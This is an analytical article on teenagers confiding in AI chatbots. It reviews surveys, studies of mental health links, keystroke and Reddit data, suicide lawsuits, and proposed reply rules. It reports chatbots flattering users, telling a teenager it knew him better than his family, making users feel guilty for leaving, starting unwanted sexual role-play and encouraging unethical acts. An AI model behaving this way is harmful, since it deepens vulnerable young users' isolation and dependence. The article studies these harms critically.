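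In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) reported an overall figure of 13.1% for a slightly different question, asked in February and March 2025. The same subtraction gives about 8% of those under 18. The share of minors who had tried this may therefore have doubled within the year, although both estimates for minors are rough.

Regular use did not grow in the same way. In early 2025, 65.5% of the users sought such advice at least monthly, but by November only 42.8% did. Both shares amount to 8 or 9% of all young people, so the growth may have come mostly from people who had tried it once or twice. In November, only about 3% of young people were asking for such advice at least weekly. Co-rumination depends on repetition, so this limits how common a chatbot version could have been. But the question was about advice, so it could miss a girl who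 just wants to complain, or a boy who, for fun, tells a chatbot about shoplifting.

The Jed Foundation (2026) asked more than 5,500 American pupils a much broader question between October 2025 and April 2026. Nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, which could include getting help with chemistry when stressed about a test. Nearly a third had asked for advice on relationships or solving problems, and just over a tenth talked to AI for companionship.

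Some percentages also apply only to people who already use chatbots. *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, in Neuroscience News, describes a Florida Atlantic University survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of the 60.2% who had used a chatbot, 49.2% had sought emotional or mental health support from one, which is about 30% of all the teenagers surveyed.

Two further estimates come from surveys. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports on a survey of nearly 40,000 pupils in Ontario. The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* reports on a smaller American survey by the foundation and the research company Surgo Health.

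| Survey | Who took part | What counted | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | English pupils, mostly 11–18 | AI chosen from a list of mental health support, past year | 2.7% |
| JED and Surgo Health | Americans aged 13–24 | Using AI for mental health | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues, early 2025 | Americans aged 12–21 | Seeking advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
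| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | Americans aged 12–21 | Ever seeking advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| University of Ottawa | Ontario pupils in grades 4–12 | Help with feelings, or advice about relationships | 21% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Ages 13–17, England and Wales | Chatbot used for mental health support, past year | 25% |
| Florida Atlantic University | Americans aged 13–17 | Emotional or mental health support | About 30% |
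| Myers and colleagues | American pupils aged 11–18 | Socioemotional support | 49.5% |
| The Jed Foundation | American middle and high school pupils | Using AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |

McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, suggest that estimates this far apart may measure different things. For this question, something like the Ontario definition seems the most useful, because it covers both feelings and quarrels, whether or not a teenager considers them mental health matters.

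The surveys differ on which teenagers confide in chatbots most. Older pupils were more likely to do so in the RAND and Ontario surveys, but younger pupils were more likely to use AI for emotional reasons in the surveys by JED and by Myers and colleagues. It was more common among girls in most of the surveys, but more common among boys in the Florida one.

### Does it help, and who else knows?

Most users say the advice helped. In the November RAND survey, 91.7% called it helpful, with two-thirds of all users choosing "somewhat helpful" and a quarter "very helpful". Among the English pupils, 55.9% called AI support helpful, 31.4% were neutral and 12.8% called it unhelpful. Some of the gap between the two surveys must come from the answer options, because RAND offered no neutral choice and a lukewarm user would probably have picked "somewhat helpful". Among the pupils surveyed by Myers and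 colleagues, 65% believed AI had helped them or a friend, and 9% reported harmful experiences.

A teenager can find advice helpful because it is good or because it is pleasant to hear. McBain and colleagues warn that high ratings may partly reflect flattery. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026) reports that one young person told Surgo's researchers the chatbot didn't challenge them and "just tells me what I want to hear". This user saw that as a failing, but a user who mistook agreement for good judgement would presumably have rated the same replies as helpful.

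The benefit may also wear off. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that young people often felt better right after using AI, but that this did not consistently lead to good experiences over time. Neutral or bad experiences were more common when AI replaced other care. Roughly this pattern would appear if the conversations soothed people without solving their problems, but people whose problems are hard to solve would also report it.

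In RAND's survey, 63.3% of users had told nobody that they sought a chatbot's advice. About 28% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. So if a chatbot gives a girl a one-sided view of her quarrel, often nobody else knows where she got it.

But teenagers who hide their chatbot use are not necessarily hiding their problems. Of the 662 English pupils who used AI for support, 92.1% had also had some other kind of support that year, and 46.1% had used formal services such as health or social care. In RAND's survey, young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot.

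These figures make it less likely that chatbots usually replace people entirely, but chatbots could still replace them for particular problems. A pupil who saw the school counsellor in October and asked a chatbot about a quarrel in March would count as having had both, even if they told no one else about the quarrel. Other support may also be inadequate, since 63.2% of the English users wanted more of it. In the survey by JED and Surgo, 65% of those who used AI for their mental health said one reason was that they had no one they trusted to confide in.

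### How large is the link with poor mental health?

The clearest evidence on teenagers comes from the Ontario survey, in which Kamilla Bonnesen and colleagues at the University of Ottawa analysed anonymous questionnaires collected from 39,761 pupils at four school boards between May 2025 and March 2026. Among pupils who had used AI for emotional reasons, 57.7% scored above a clinical threshold for emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others. Emotional problems were therefore 1.98 times as common among these users (95% confidence interval 1.91 to 2.04), according to Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids*.

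With so many pupils, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. But the threshold must be fairly low, because the two percentages together imply that about 35% of all the pupils were above it. Many of those troubled pupils would not need a psychiatrist.

Okechukwu and colleagues instead asked which pupils were more likely to use AI for support. The odds were 46% higher for each standard deviation increase in depression and anxiety symptoms, 58% higher for pupils who were often lonely than for those who were not, and 39% higher for pupils who had ever harmed themselves than for those who had not. Each estimate adjusts for the other two factors and for characteristics such as gender and ethnicity. But so few pupils used AI this way that a pupil one standard deviation above average in symptoms would have had only about a 4% chance of doing so.

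JED found links in the same direction. Pupils who used AI when distressed had poorer mental health, as did those who used it for problem-solving advice or companionship. All these groups were also lonelier and more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. JED doesn't give the size of these links, so it can't be compared with the size of the Ontario ones. All the pupils also attended schools enrolled in JED's own programmes, and these schools may not be typical.

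What teenagers use AI for seems to matter more than whether they use it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Lives of Young Adults*, Maheux, Maes and Buck (2026) found that young adults who used AI for learning and exploration were less depressed, anxious and lonely. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviews research linking the use of AI for social or emotional needs to worse mental health. The Ontario results fit this pattern less well, because pupils who used AI more for schoolwork also had somewhat more emotional problems.

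The contrast between learning and emotional use weakens the case against chatbots in general, but it is consistent with two explanations. Talking to a chatbot about problems may be worse for people than studying with one, or people who have more problems may be more likely to talk to a chatbot about them.

### How a harmless chatbot could look harmful

A confounder is a third factor that affects both chatbot use and mental health. Imagine 1,000 pupils, 400 of whom have parents who argue constantly. Of those 400, 70% have emotional problems and 160 confide in a chatbot. Of the other 600, 12% have emotional problems and 50 confide in one. Suppose the chatbots have no effect, so that within each group, pupils who confide in one are as likely to have problems as those who don't.

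| Pupils with emotional problems | Confide in a chatbot | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Parents argue | 112 of 160 (70%) | 168 of 240 (70%) |
| Parents don't argue | 6 of 50 (12%) | 66 of 550 (12%) |
| All pupils | 118 of 210 (56%) | 234 of 790 (30%) |

The numbers in the bottom row are close to the Ontario result, but the chatbots did not cause them. The chatbots look harmful only because most of the pupils who confide in them have parents who argue.

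Reverse causation could produce the same totals. Suppose parents play no part, but distress makes pupils more likely to confide in a chatbot, so that 118 of the 352 pupils with emotional problems (34%) do so, compared with 92 of the other 648 (14%). The bottom row of the table would be the same. It would also be the same if a chatbot had made some of those 118 pupils unhappy, so researchers can't distinguish these possibilities with a single survey.

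Researchers can remove a confounder they have measured by comparing pupils within each row. Bonnesen and colleagues made a similar comparison using statistical models, adjusting for demographics, loneliness, pupils' sense of mattering to others and use of AI for schoolwork. The adjustment reduced the excess of emotional problems among pupils who used AI for emotional reasons from 98% to 26%, so the measured differences account for about three-quarters of it.

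The remaining 26% could overstate or understate any harm from chatbots. Some of it may come from confounders that the researchers did not measure or measured imprecisely. But if chatbots make pupils lonelier and the loneliness then makes them depressed, adjusting for loneliness would hide part of the harm. Bonnesen points out that the results don't show that AI is the cause, and treats this kind of use as a possible sign that a young person needs more support from people.

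The survey by JED and Surgo provides some evidence for a confounder much like the arguing parents. Young people were two to three times as likely to have used AI for their mental health if their caregivers hadn't supported them when they asked for help, or if they hadn't known that professional help was possible. An unsupportive parent could easily cause both the distress and the search for another listener.

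### Studies that follow people over time

In the most relevant published study of adolescents, a Chinese one described by Nagata and colleagues, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. Reverse causation would produce this pattern. The distressed teenagers became more dependent partly because they used AI to escape their feelings and to find social connection. However, the study was about dependence, which is narrower than confiding. A girl who talks to a chatbot about a quarrel for an hour each night might not feel dependent on it.

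A second study of young people may give a different answer. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who also worked on the young adult study, told NPR in October 2026 that preliminary data suggested an effect in both directions, with worse mental health leading children to seek out AI and AI use possibly making their difficulties worse. NPR described a study by Maheux's group of middle-school pupils in one state as soon to be published, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. The size of any effect, and how well the researchers dealt with confounding, will matter more than whether the effect runs in both directions.

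Research on adults has also found signs that the link runs in both directions, depending on how loneliness was measured. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

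The broader measure is steadier, so a bad day is less likely to distort it, but it may also be slow to register a real change. Emotional isolation could also be the part of loneliness that a chatbot affects. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Their results make it reasonable to suspect that loneliness leads to chatbot use, which then leads to more loneliness, but the evidence for the second step is weaker.

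Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to an experiment in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*. In an emulated trial, researchers describe the randomized trial they would like to run and then imitate it with existing data, usually by weighting the people who did something and those who didn't so that the two groups are similar at the start. This study used surveys of American adults between June 2024 and January 2025, and counted using generative AI at least several times a week as the treatment.

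Frequent users ended up 0.18 points lower than other people on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval ran from 0.94 points lower to 0.59 points higher, so a large average harm is unlikely. An earlier one-time survey, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, had found 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression among daily users. Together, these results suggest that depressed adults were already more likely to use AI often, although the samples and definitions differed.

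The emulated trial is much less informative about confiding, because it counted any use of AI, including at work. If one in ten frequent users confided in a chatbot and their scores rose by three points while everyone else's stayed the same, the average would rise by only 0.3 points, well within the confidence interval. Perlis and colleagues looked for groups with a larger effect and found none, but only 3,109 of the 19,099 participants came back for the follow-up, and those who didn't may have included people whose depression had worsened. Perlis and colleagues say they can't exclude harm to vulnerable people.

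### What the surveys leave out

To test deviancy training, a survey would need to measure how a chatbot responds to talk of rule-breaking and whether the teenager then breaks more rules. None of these surveys measured both. The Youth Endowment Fund did ask about violence and found that 44% of teenagers who had committed serious violence had used a chatbot for mental health support, compared with 23% of those unaffected by serious violence.

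These teenagers also seek more help elsewhere, which makes the chatbot figures less alarming. About nine in ten of those affected by serious violence, as victims or perpetrators, had gone online for some kind of mental health support, compared with 48% of the rest, which is nearly the same ratio as for chatbots. Perpetrators were also much more likely to have a diagnosed mental health or neurodevelopmental condition (81% against 19%). The simplest explanation is that violent teenagers have more problems and look for more help everywhere. Some of the teenagers for whom an approving listener would be most dangerous are already talking to chatbots, but the figures don't show whether they talk about violence or how the chatbots reply.

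The Florida survey, by Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, comes closest to measuring what chatbots say to teenagers. In it, 18.7% of teenagers said a chatbot had encouraged them to do something unethical or illegal, and 15.2% said one had prompted risky behaviour. Thirteen-year-olds reported these experiences more often than older teenagers. "Unethical" could cover anything from violence to having a chatbot write an essay, and the survey did not show whether anyone followed the encouragement. Some teenagers also give joke answers in anonymous surveys, though these are unlikely to explain a figure as high as 18.7%.

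Hinduja and Patchin also asked about encouragement, whereas a friend in deviancy training mostly laughs at what he hears. A chatbot that responded to the boy's shoplifting story with laughter but never suggested stealing might not count as encouraging him. Nagata and colleagues found little other research on externalizing problems. They cite one survey in which children who used generative AI were more aggressive and had more trouble paying attention, but it measured them only once and covered AI use in general. They also describe research in which adolescents took more risks after an animated character encouraged them to, and fewer after one discouraged them. This is more direct evidence that a virtual agent can influence teenagers' choices, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot could do so just by laughing at a story about something they had already done.

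Researchers have studied co-rumination even less. RAND asked how often young people sought advice, but frequent requests don't show that they kept returning to the same problem. Nagata and colleagues mention a study of adults that linked social anxiety to problematic chatbot use through loneliness and rumination. That rumination was solitary, and the study treats it as a reason for using the chatbot, so it can't show how the conversations affected rumination.

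A survey would need to measure something closer to what a 15-year-old from Texas described to NPR. He had been so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be all right and his grades would still be fine. Each answer might have calmed him only briefly, leading him to ask again, or the answers might have gotten him through the week. A survey question about whether he used AI when stressed would get the same answer in either case.

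## What do teenagers' real conversations with chatbots look like?

Most young people who use chatbots type very little to them, usually to get a task done. A minority write far more, often in violent or sexual role-play, and some say on Reddit that they can't stop. Little of this clearly resembles deviancy training or co-rumination. But the largest set of records omits the chatbots' replies, and the researchers who coded it were not looking for either process.

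### How much teenagers type

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) measured chatbot use on the devices of 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. Their parents had installed monitoring software from a company called Aura, which logged when a child typed into a chatbot app, so the results don't rely on anyone's memory. Half of those aged 15 to 17 had used a chatbot app, as had 42% of those aged 13 and 14.

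The median user spent 0.18 minutes a day on chatbots, or about 11 seconds. A girl who typed about a quarrel for 20 minutes one evening and then didn't use the app for almost four months would have roughly that average. The mean was 13 times higher, at 2.37 minutes, because a few users typed far more than the rest, with the heaviest averaging nearly three hours a day.

Young people spent about 1.5 minutes on chatbots for every 100 minutes they spent on social apps. With so little use, a chatbot is unlikely to reproduce deviancy training or co-rumination in the typical user, and any harm would probably be concentrated among heavy users. Those who used chatbots more also tended to use social apps more (a correlation of 0.20). This gives little support to the idea that chatbots displace friends, although teenagers who are always on their phones will do more of both. About four in ten chatbot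 users had at some point typed to one between 10 pm and 4 am, when most friends would be asleep.

These figures are probably too low. They rely mainly on typing, so they can miss time spent reading replies. They also leave out chatbots inside other apps, such as Snapchat's. The figures date from early 2025, and surveys suggest that more teenagers have tried confiding in chatbots since then.

### What they type

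*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, a July 2026 paper by Maheux and eight colleagues, describes what 3,363 young Aura users typed into 88 chatbot apps between January and September 2025. Six of the nine researchers work for Aura, and two of them own shares in it. Aura sells its software to parents, so it stands to gain if they worry about what their children are typing.

The researchers grouped the messages into "app-days", each containing everything one person typed into one app on one day. A typical app-day had six messages and 45 words. An OpenAI model then labelled each app-day with every theme that appeared in it, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels against those of human coders. The last column of the table shows the number of app-days with each theme divided by the number of users who ever raised it.

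| Theme | Share of users | Share of app-days | App-days per user who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a task done or a question answered | 83% | 62% | 9.4 |
| Violence | 21% | 15% | 9.2 |
| Sexual role-play | 16% | 15% | 11.8 |
| Romantic role-play | 15% | 8% | 7.1 |
| Friendly conversation | 25% | 6% | 3.1 |
| Support with sadness, worry or loneliness | 12% | 3% | 3.1 |
| Preparing for a real conversation | 15% | 3% | 2.4 |
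| Support with anger or frustration | 8% | 1% | 2.3 |

The figure for violence isn't evidence of deviant talk, because the label covers any message that describes violence, including a punch in a made-up story. No theme covers rule-breaking, so a boy's boast about stealing an energy drink would probably count as friendly conversation, which includes telling the chatbot personal stories. The researchers did see a lot of explicit, violent sexual role-play, which is worrying whether or not it is related to deviancy training.

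App-days with violence also had the most words, which Maheux and colleagues take as a sign of greater engagement. The labeling method may partly explain the difference, because a single violent message is enough to label the whole app-day, and a day with thousands of words has many more chances to include one than a day with 45. Stories also take more words than homework questions.

The last column is the closest measure of repetition in these data. Young people who sought support with sadness, worry or loneliness did so on about three app-days each, over up to nine months. Close friends co-ruminate far more often, but the average could hide a few young people who sought support nightly. A girl who retold her quarrel five times in one evening would count only once. Her messages could also fall under several themes, depending on whether she complained about the classmate, said she was sad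 or asked what to text back. The researchers suggest that some young people may cope with distress through role-play, which the support themes would miss.

Violence and sexual role-play were more common among younger users. Violence appeared in 15 to 24% of app-days among children under 12, compared with 6 to 8% at ages 16 and 17. Parents reported the ages, and some are wrong, since the records list eight users as one year old. Whole families may also share some of the devices.

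It is unclear whether the sample overstates or understates children's risky use. Users could turn off the recording keyboard, and those with something to hide had the most reason to do so, so the researchers think they may have underestimated risky use. But parents may also be more likely to buy monitoring software for a child who already worries them, which would raise the figures.

The missing replies are a bigger problem, because keystrokes cannot show whether a chatbot encouraged a violent story, objected to it or started it.

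### What teenagers write about their chatbots

Teenagers' own accounts describe some of what the chatbots did. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI, written by users who said they were 13 to 17 years old. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit", so most came from teenagers who already thought they might have a problem. Teenagers who use chatbots only briefly and then move on to other activities have no reason to write such posts.

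In 60 of the posts (19%), teenagers were frustrated by how much they used the app, and in 43 (14%) they described feeling attached to a character. In another 39 (12%), they described using the app to cope with stress or distress. One teenager wrote about getting characters to offer comfort and say they believed in the writer, just to feel good. Others used the app to vent or to escape from everything.

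Venting to a chatbot could easily turn into co-rumination, but using one to escape is closer to distraction. A teenager who spends the evening in a fantasy story may be trying not to think about a quarrel instead of going over it.

The posts about quitting look more like the co-rumination loop. In 15 of them, teenagers described giving up the app and then returning to it, and some said they reinstalled it whenever they felt low. If the app relieves a bad mood for an hour, they have a reason to return the next time they feel bad. In 18 posts, teenagers said they used it less once they made friends, started a relationship or had other things to do. This suggests that the characters had been a substitute for something missing from their lives, which fits the survey evidence that lonely people seek chatbots out. In another 17, teenagers said they lost interest when the company's filters made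 the conversations duller.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, searched much more widely. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and ended with 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. A language model judged which posts teenagers had probably written, using clues such as mentions of exams or parents, but nobody could verify the writers' ages. A model also chose the quotations and was told to look especially for dependence, distress and difficulty stopping. Because the selection favored these problems, the 44% of posts that contributed to a theme about the costs of dependence can't be read as a rate among teenagers.

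The individual accounts are more useful than the counts. One user described a chatbot as a therapist, friend and partner that never asked for anything in return. A co-ruminating friend, by contrast, brings problems of her own. Another user said that getting most of what they wanted from a chatbot had made it harder for real people to meet their expectations, which is what Ha and colleagues fear. But one user gained enough confidence from practising romantic conversations to tell a crush how they felt, and another found it easier to describe panic through a role-play scene than to explain it directly to someone.

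Some characters also produced messages that made it harder for users to leave. One user said that a character seemed upset whenever they mentioned going away for a while. Another knew the chatbot wasn't real but felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt it. These messages encouraged users to keep talking to the character, whatever the subject, unlike a co-ruminating friend's questions, which keep the conversation on a problem.

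One user kept reminding a chatbot character of things they had told it, but it kept forgetting them. Such forgetting might increase repetition, because a girl who wants advice about a quarrel would have to explain it from the beginning each time.

Several users reported that characters turned conversations sexual against the users' wishes. One user had set up a character as a parent, and another had told the character that they were underage. If these accounts are accurate, chatbots may have started some of the sexual role-play in Aura's data.

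Neither analysis of Reddit posts has a theme for going over the same problem repeatedly or for boasting about breaking rules, but this is only weak evidence that such conversations are rare. A boy who enjoys a chatbot's reaction to his shoplifting stories probably wouldn't see it as an addiction, so searches for posts about dependence would be unlikely to find him.

### The court cases

Lawsuits have made parts of some conversations public that Aura's keyboard and Reddit would not have captured in full. The lawsuits concern teenagers who died by suicide, so these conversations are among the most extreme.

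Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that the product had drawn him into an intense romantic and sexual attachment and that a character had continued the romance after he expressed suicidal thoughts. The company denied responsibility and argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that stage and let most of the case proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death. Character.AI has since declared bankruptcy, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

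Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts and drawn him away from his family. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of ChatGPT's messages from the family's testimony to the US Senate. ChatGPT told Adam that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, while it had seen everything and was "Still listening. Still your friend."

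If that message is typical of the conversations, they went beyond co-rumination. Two girls who go over a quarrel together may become closer without either having to claim that she knows the other better than her family does. A teenager who believed such a message might stop confiding in the people who could have disagreed with the chatbot.

Adults have shown a milder shift in whom they want to confide in. Shi and colleagues report that in the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, people assigned to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT became 10.3% less inclined to prefer a human for such conversations. Those assigned impersonal topics hardly changed. These were stated preferences, and people may not act on them.

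In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that his suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms by getting around its safeguards. It also said that the quoted excerpts needed more context. Both sides could be right about what the transcript contains, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and deepen a teenager's isolation in another.

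The Raines' suit is one of a growing number against OpenAI in California. A single coordinated proceeding now covers many of them, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, citing its models' sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users and builds dependency. As of 1 December 2026, it was still unclear whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible for the deaths, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

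One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), the legal group that filed it, accuses OpenAI of negligence that led to his death. His father told KQED that the conversations had convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. This suggests that the conversations kept returning to one idea, as co-rumination does, but we can't tell from the count who kept raising it or how long the sessions were.

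### What a case can show

A genuine transcript can prove that a chatbot sent a particular message to a particular teenager, and one such message is enough to refute a claim that the product never sends messages of that kind. A transcript can also show the order of events, such as whether the teenager mentioned despair before the chatbot did.

A transcript from a lawsuit can't show how often such messages occur. Lawyers start with a death and look back at the conversations before it, so their cases leave out conversations that ended well, such as one that ended with a girl calling her sister. A family's complaint could read the same whether a chatbot affirms despair in one of every ten conversations with unhappy teenagers or one of every 10,000.

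Cause is harder still to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot. A teenager may have turned to the chatbot out of despair, the conversations may have deepened that despair, or both. A court can examine medical records and hear from people who knew the teenager, which a survey cannot do, but it still has only one case and nothing to compare it with.

The same caution applies to stories of rescue. One teenager in the smaller Reddit study wrote about dropping out of school at 15, seeing many therapists and finding no reason to keep going. The teenager said that discovering Character.AI changed everything. The post is evidence that a teenager can experience a chatbot as a lifeline, but it doesn't show how many do or whether this teenager would have recovered anyway.

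### The missing records

Researchers need complete conversations that teenagers and their parents have agreed to share, with coders classifying each turn by both the user and the chatbot. If Aura's keyboard had recorded the boy typing that he took a can, then that it was actually three, and then that he might try headphones next, the recording would show his talk escalating but not how the chatbot replied. The chatbot might have expressed amusement, asked a neutral question or told him to stop, in which case he might have been showing off in defiance. Dishion's coders could tell these cases apart because they had filmed the friend as well.

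Coders would need several weeks of the girl's conversations, since she might first describe the quarrel on Monday and be describing it for the fifth time on Friday. They could then see whether the chatbot's questions led her back to the classmate's message or towards a plan, and whether she or the chatbot brought the subject up again. Consent would also let other researchers check the coding. Maheux and the Aura researchers didn't have users' individual consent to quote their messages, so they published invented examples to protect users' privacy.

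Teenagers who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, and they may be more careful because they know someone will read their messages. Turning off Aura's keyboard raises much the same problem. AI companies already have both sides of many of these conversations, and Maheux and the Aura researchers think the companies can probably see patterns like these in their own data.

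## What should a chatbot do instead of simply agreeing?

A chatbot can be kind to a teenager without taking the teenager's side. The peer studies and the experiments with adults suggest five rules for chatbots: acknowledge the feeling without endorsing the action, don't reward boasts about rule-breaking, bring in the other person's view, notice when a teenager keeps returning to the same problem, and guide the teenager back to friends and adults. Nobody has tested these rules with teenagers over months, so none has strong support. Support is moderate for rules favoured by the experiments with adults and weak for those based on correlations or inferred from the peer studies. Companies and lawmakers have done more to handle crises, restrict sexual content and limit time spent than to reduce everyday agreement, although several new American laws restrict flattery.

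### The rules and their support

Acknowledging a feeling without endorsing an action depends on small differences in wording. "A message like that would hurt most people" acknowledges the girl's hurt, while "You have every right to be furious" takes her side, because whether she has that right depends on what happened. The evidence that acknowledgment can be separated from endorsement is moderate. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, warmth alone did not make adults more certain they were right, and in the extremism tests, ChatGPT often validated feelings but rarely accepted extremist claims. The chatbot also doesn't need to claim feelings of its own for the girl to feel understood.

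Giving boasts no reward is harder, because the chatbot also has to stay willing to talk. Consider the boy whose usual listeners approve of 10% of his remarks about shoplifting and 50% of his other remarks. Suppose he now makes half of each kind of remark to a chatbot that approves of 10% of those about shoplifting and 90% of the rest. His overall chances of approval become 10% and 70%, so talk of shoplifting is a seventh as likely to win approval as other talk, compared with a fifth before he had the chatbot. But if the chatbot approves of only 10% of his remarks on any subject, the overall chances are 10% and 30%. Talk of shoplifting is then a third as likely to win approval, so he has less reason to avoid it than he did without the chatbot. If approval works this way, a chatbot should show little interest when he talks about shoplifting but respond with enthusiasm to other subjects, such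 as a maths test.

The chatbot could reply to the boy's energy drink story briefly and in an even tone. It would ask about something else in his day rather than how he got past the guard, since interest in the method is also a reward. If he mentions that he was scared, or that he wonders about paying for the can, the chatbot should show more interest to encourage those remarks. The evidence for this approach is weak, because the studies of filmed boys are correlational and the adults in Simon and Baum's experiment hardly responded to approval. The boy might also react to a flat reply by telling a bigger story, since behaviour that loses its usual reward often increases for a while before it fades.

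The evidence for bringing in the other person's view depends on how the chatbot does it. Raising an objection has moderate support, because adults who heard one were more willing to apologise than adults whose chatbot agreed with them. There is less evidence for simply listing perspectives, which Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot did with little effect. A specific question is probably better than a list. The girl can answer "What had you sent her just before that?" by scrolling up, and the answer may change her account of what happened.

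When a teenager brings up the same problem in a third conversation, the chatbot should ask whether anything new has happened. The number three is arbitrary, but she needs one conversation to tell the story and might reasonably want another to add something she left out. If something new has happened, she isn't simply going over old ground. If nothing has, the chatbot can move to reappraisal (looking for another way to understand an event) or to one thing she could do next. Evidence from the breakup chatbot *overit* gives moderate support for guided reappraisal in adults. The support for counting returns is weak because it comes from uneven findings on co-brooding and co-reflection.

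The evidence for directing teenagers back to friends and adults is also weak. Texting a fellow student eased loneliness in the trial with first-term students, but researchers had assigned them to do it. Nobody has shown that a teenager will call a friend because a chatbot suggested it. A chatbot can easily add "talk to someone you trust" to every reply, but teenagers can easily ignore it, so the suggestion should name a person and a purpose. The choice of person matters because some friends would only ask to hear the problem again, and some parents are the cause of it.

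### One quarrel, two chatbots

Suppose the girl opens the same chat on Thursday night, for the third time that week, and types that she can't stop thinking about "whatever". An agreeable chatbot tells her that the message was dismissive and that she deserves better, then asks what she thinks the classmate meant. This endorses a belief about the classmate and sends her back to a question that only the classmate can answer. A better reply is "It still stings, and a message like that would hurt most people. Has anything happened since Tuesday?" She gets the same sympathy, but her answer will show whether she has something new to discuss or is going over the same message again.

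She answers that nothing has happened, but that the classmate was obviously trying to humiliate her. The agreeable chatbot says it sounds as though the classmate wanted an audience, and asks who else saw the message. The other chatbot replies, "She might have been. She might also have been annoyed and typing in a hurry. What had you sent her just before?" It asks about the part of the exchange the girl left out instead of telling her she is wrong, which it has no way of knowing.

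The girl admits that she called the classmate two-faced, and adds that she is going to get her dropped from Saturday's party. The agreeable chatbot tells her that protecting her peace is valid and offers to help word the message to the host. The better reply is "Not wanting to face her on Saturday is understandable. Getting her dropped would probably make your friends pick sides. What would you like things to be like by Sunday?" This reply accepts her wish to avoid the classmate but objects to the plan by naming a likely consequence, without calling her unkind. The question then shifts her attention from what the classmate did to what she wants.

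The girl types that she just wants it to be over. The agreeable chatbot tells her it is always there if she needs to talk. The other chatbot suggests a message, "I was harsh on Tuesday, can we talk before the party?", and says her older sister could read it before she sends it. This gives the sister something specific to do, and she may know things about the classmate that the chatbot doesn't. The reply contains no new question, so the girl can close the app without leaving one unanswered.

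The girl might protest at any point that the chatbot is supposed to be on her side, and chatbots tend to back down when users push. If the chatbot withdrew a valid objection, it would teach her that pushing works. It could instead repeat its sympathy, stand by its objection and let her decide.

### Objections

A teenager who wants agreement can find it elsewhere. Most of the young adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study preferred the chatbot that talked like a friend, and some Character.AI users on Reddit lost interest when filters made the conversations duller. If the boy's assistant refuses to discuss shoplifting, or lectures him about it, he may move to a product with fewer safeguards and tell it more. This is a good argument against refusals and lectures, but a weaker one against the rules above, which let him keep talking and only require the assistant to show less excitement about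 one subject. *Overit* challenged its users and they still generally found it empathetic, though they were adults who had volunteered to be helped. Some teenagers would probably leave anyway. Nobody has measured how many would leave or where they would go, and both matter a great deal.

Many young people who use AI for their mental health say they have no one they trust to confide in, and for them a suggestion like "ask your sister" may be useless or painful. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. Among children with special educational needs or certain health conditions, the figure was 50%. These children have the most to lose if a chatbot responds coldly or keeps telling them to talk to someone else.

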